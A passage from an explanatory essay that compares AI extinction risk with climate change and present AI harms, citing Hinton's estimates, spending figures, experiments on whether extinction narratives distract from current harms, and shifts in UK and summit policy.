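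Scientists can also estimate fairly well how much delay would worsen climate change. People emit about 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, including emissions from deforestation. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, estimates that every 1,000 billion tonnes warms the planet by about 0.45°C. Delaying the whole path to net zero by a year would therefore add about 0.02°C, and most of that warming would last for centuries. This estimate doesn't include the possibility that the extra warming crosses a tipping point.

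VentureBeat's *AI doom, AI boom and the possible destruction of humanity* reports Ng's view that climate change and future pandemics are the real existential dangers and that AI is part of the solution. Truong and colleagues' podcast data include six optimistic arguments that advanced AI would help humanity survive other threats. If so, slowing AI could make climate change worse. But to support this argument, we would need to know how much AI would cut emissions, net of what its data centres add, and whether today's AI could do the same job without the more dangerous systems that worry Hinton.

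In December 2024 Hinton told the BBC that there was a 10% to 20% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 30 years. In August 2025 he suggested that AI should have something like a mother's instinct to protect people, but admitted that he didn't know how to build it. So there was still no remedy that people knew how to apply, which was the condition he had stressed in 2023.

Hinton's lower figure equals about 0.35% a year, or 28 million expected deaths a year at today's population. The World Health Organization has estimated that climate change will cause about 250,000 extra deaths a year between 2030 and 2050, counting only a few causes such as heat and malaria. On these numbers, removing 1% of the yearly AI risk would save slightly more lives than preventing all those climate deaths. That is a strong case if Hinton's figure is roughly right and research can remove 1% of the risk, but the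 figure is his personal estimate and he has shown no way to achieve the reduction.

It is also unclear how much the two causes compete. The Climate Policy Initiative, a research group, counted about $1.9 trillion of climate finance in 2023, much of it commercial investment in things like solar farms and electric cars. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, estimated that people spent about $50 million in 2020 on reducing catastrophic risks from AI. AI companies have surely increased their safety spending since then. Even so, spending on AI risk could grow many times over without taking a noticeable share of the money for climate change. A charity or a graduate may still have to choose between the two, and the small AI budget may be a reason to expect more from each extra dollar spent on AI risk.

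### Do worries about AI compete with each other?

The claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms is one of the few in this debate that researchers have tested. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic danger, while others read about its immediate effects on society or its benefits.

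Study participants were much more worried about present AI harms, such as biased decisions and lost jobs, than about extinction. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, an account of the study, reports that they lived in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophe made participants more afraid of catastrophe, but present harms still worried them more.

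These experiments are good evidence against a simple version of the distraction argument, in which a person who worries more about extinction worries less about bias. But reading a few headlines differs from following the news for years. People can also become more worried about both problems at once, whereas a government has to divide a limited budget between them. The experiments didn't test how officials divide budgets or how editors choose stories.

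*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the study, concludes that people should generally assume such claims of distraction are false. That seems reasonable for public concern, but whether the two kinds of work compete for money and staff depends on who controls those resources. A company with a growing budget could pay for both, while a regulator with ten engineers might have to choose.

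When the British government launched its AI Safety Institute in 2023, it wanted the institute to study risks ranging from bias and misinformation to a complete loss of human control. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and narrowed its work to serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. The institute stopped focusing on some present harms but kept working on others, such as AI-assisted crime.

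The AI summits of 2023 and 2024 focused on safety, but Brookings reports that policymakers at the 2025 summit in Paris moved away from existential risks, and welcomes the change. Present harms may not have gained attention as a result. The US vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities and not its safety, and the United States and Britain declined to sign a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. Economic growth may have been governments' main competing concern in Paris, and pursuing it could take time and money from work on both present harms and existential risks.
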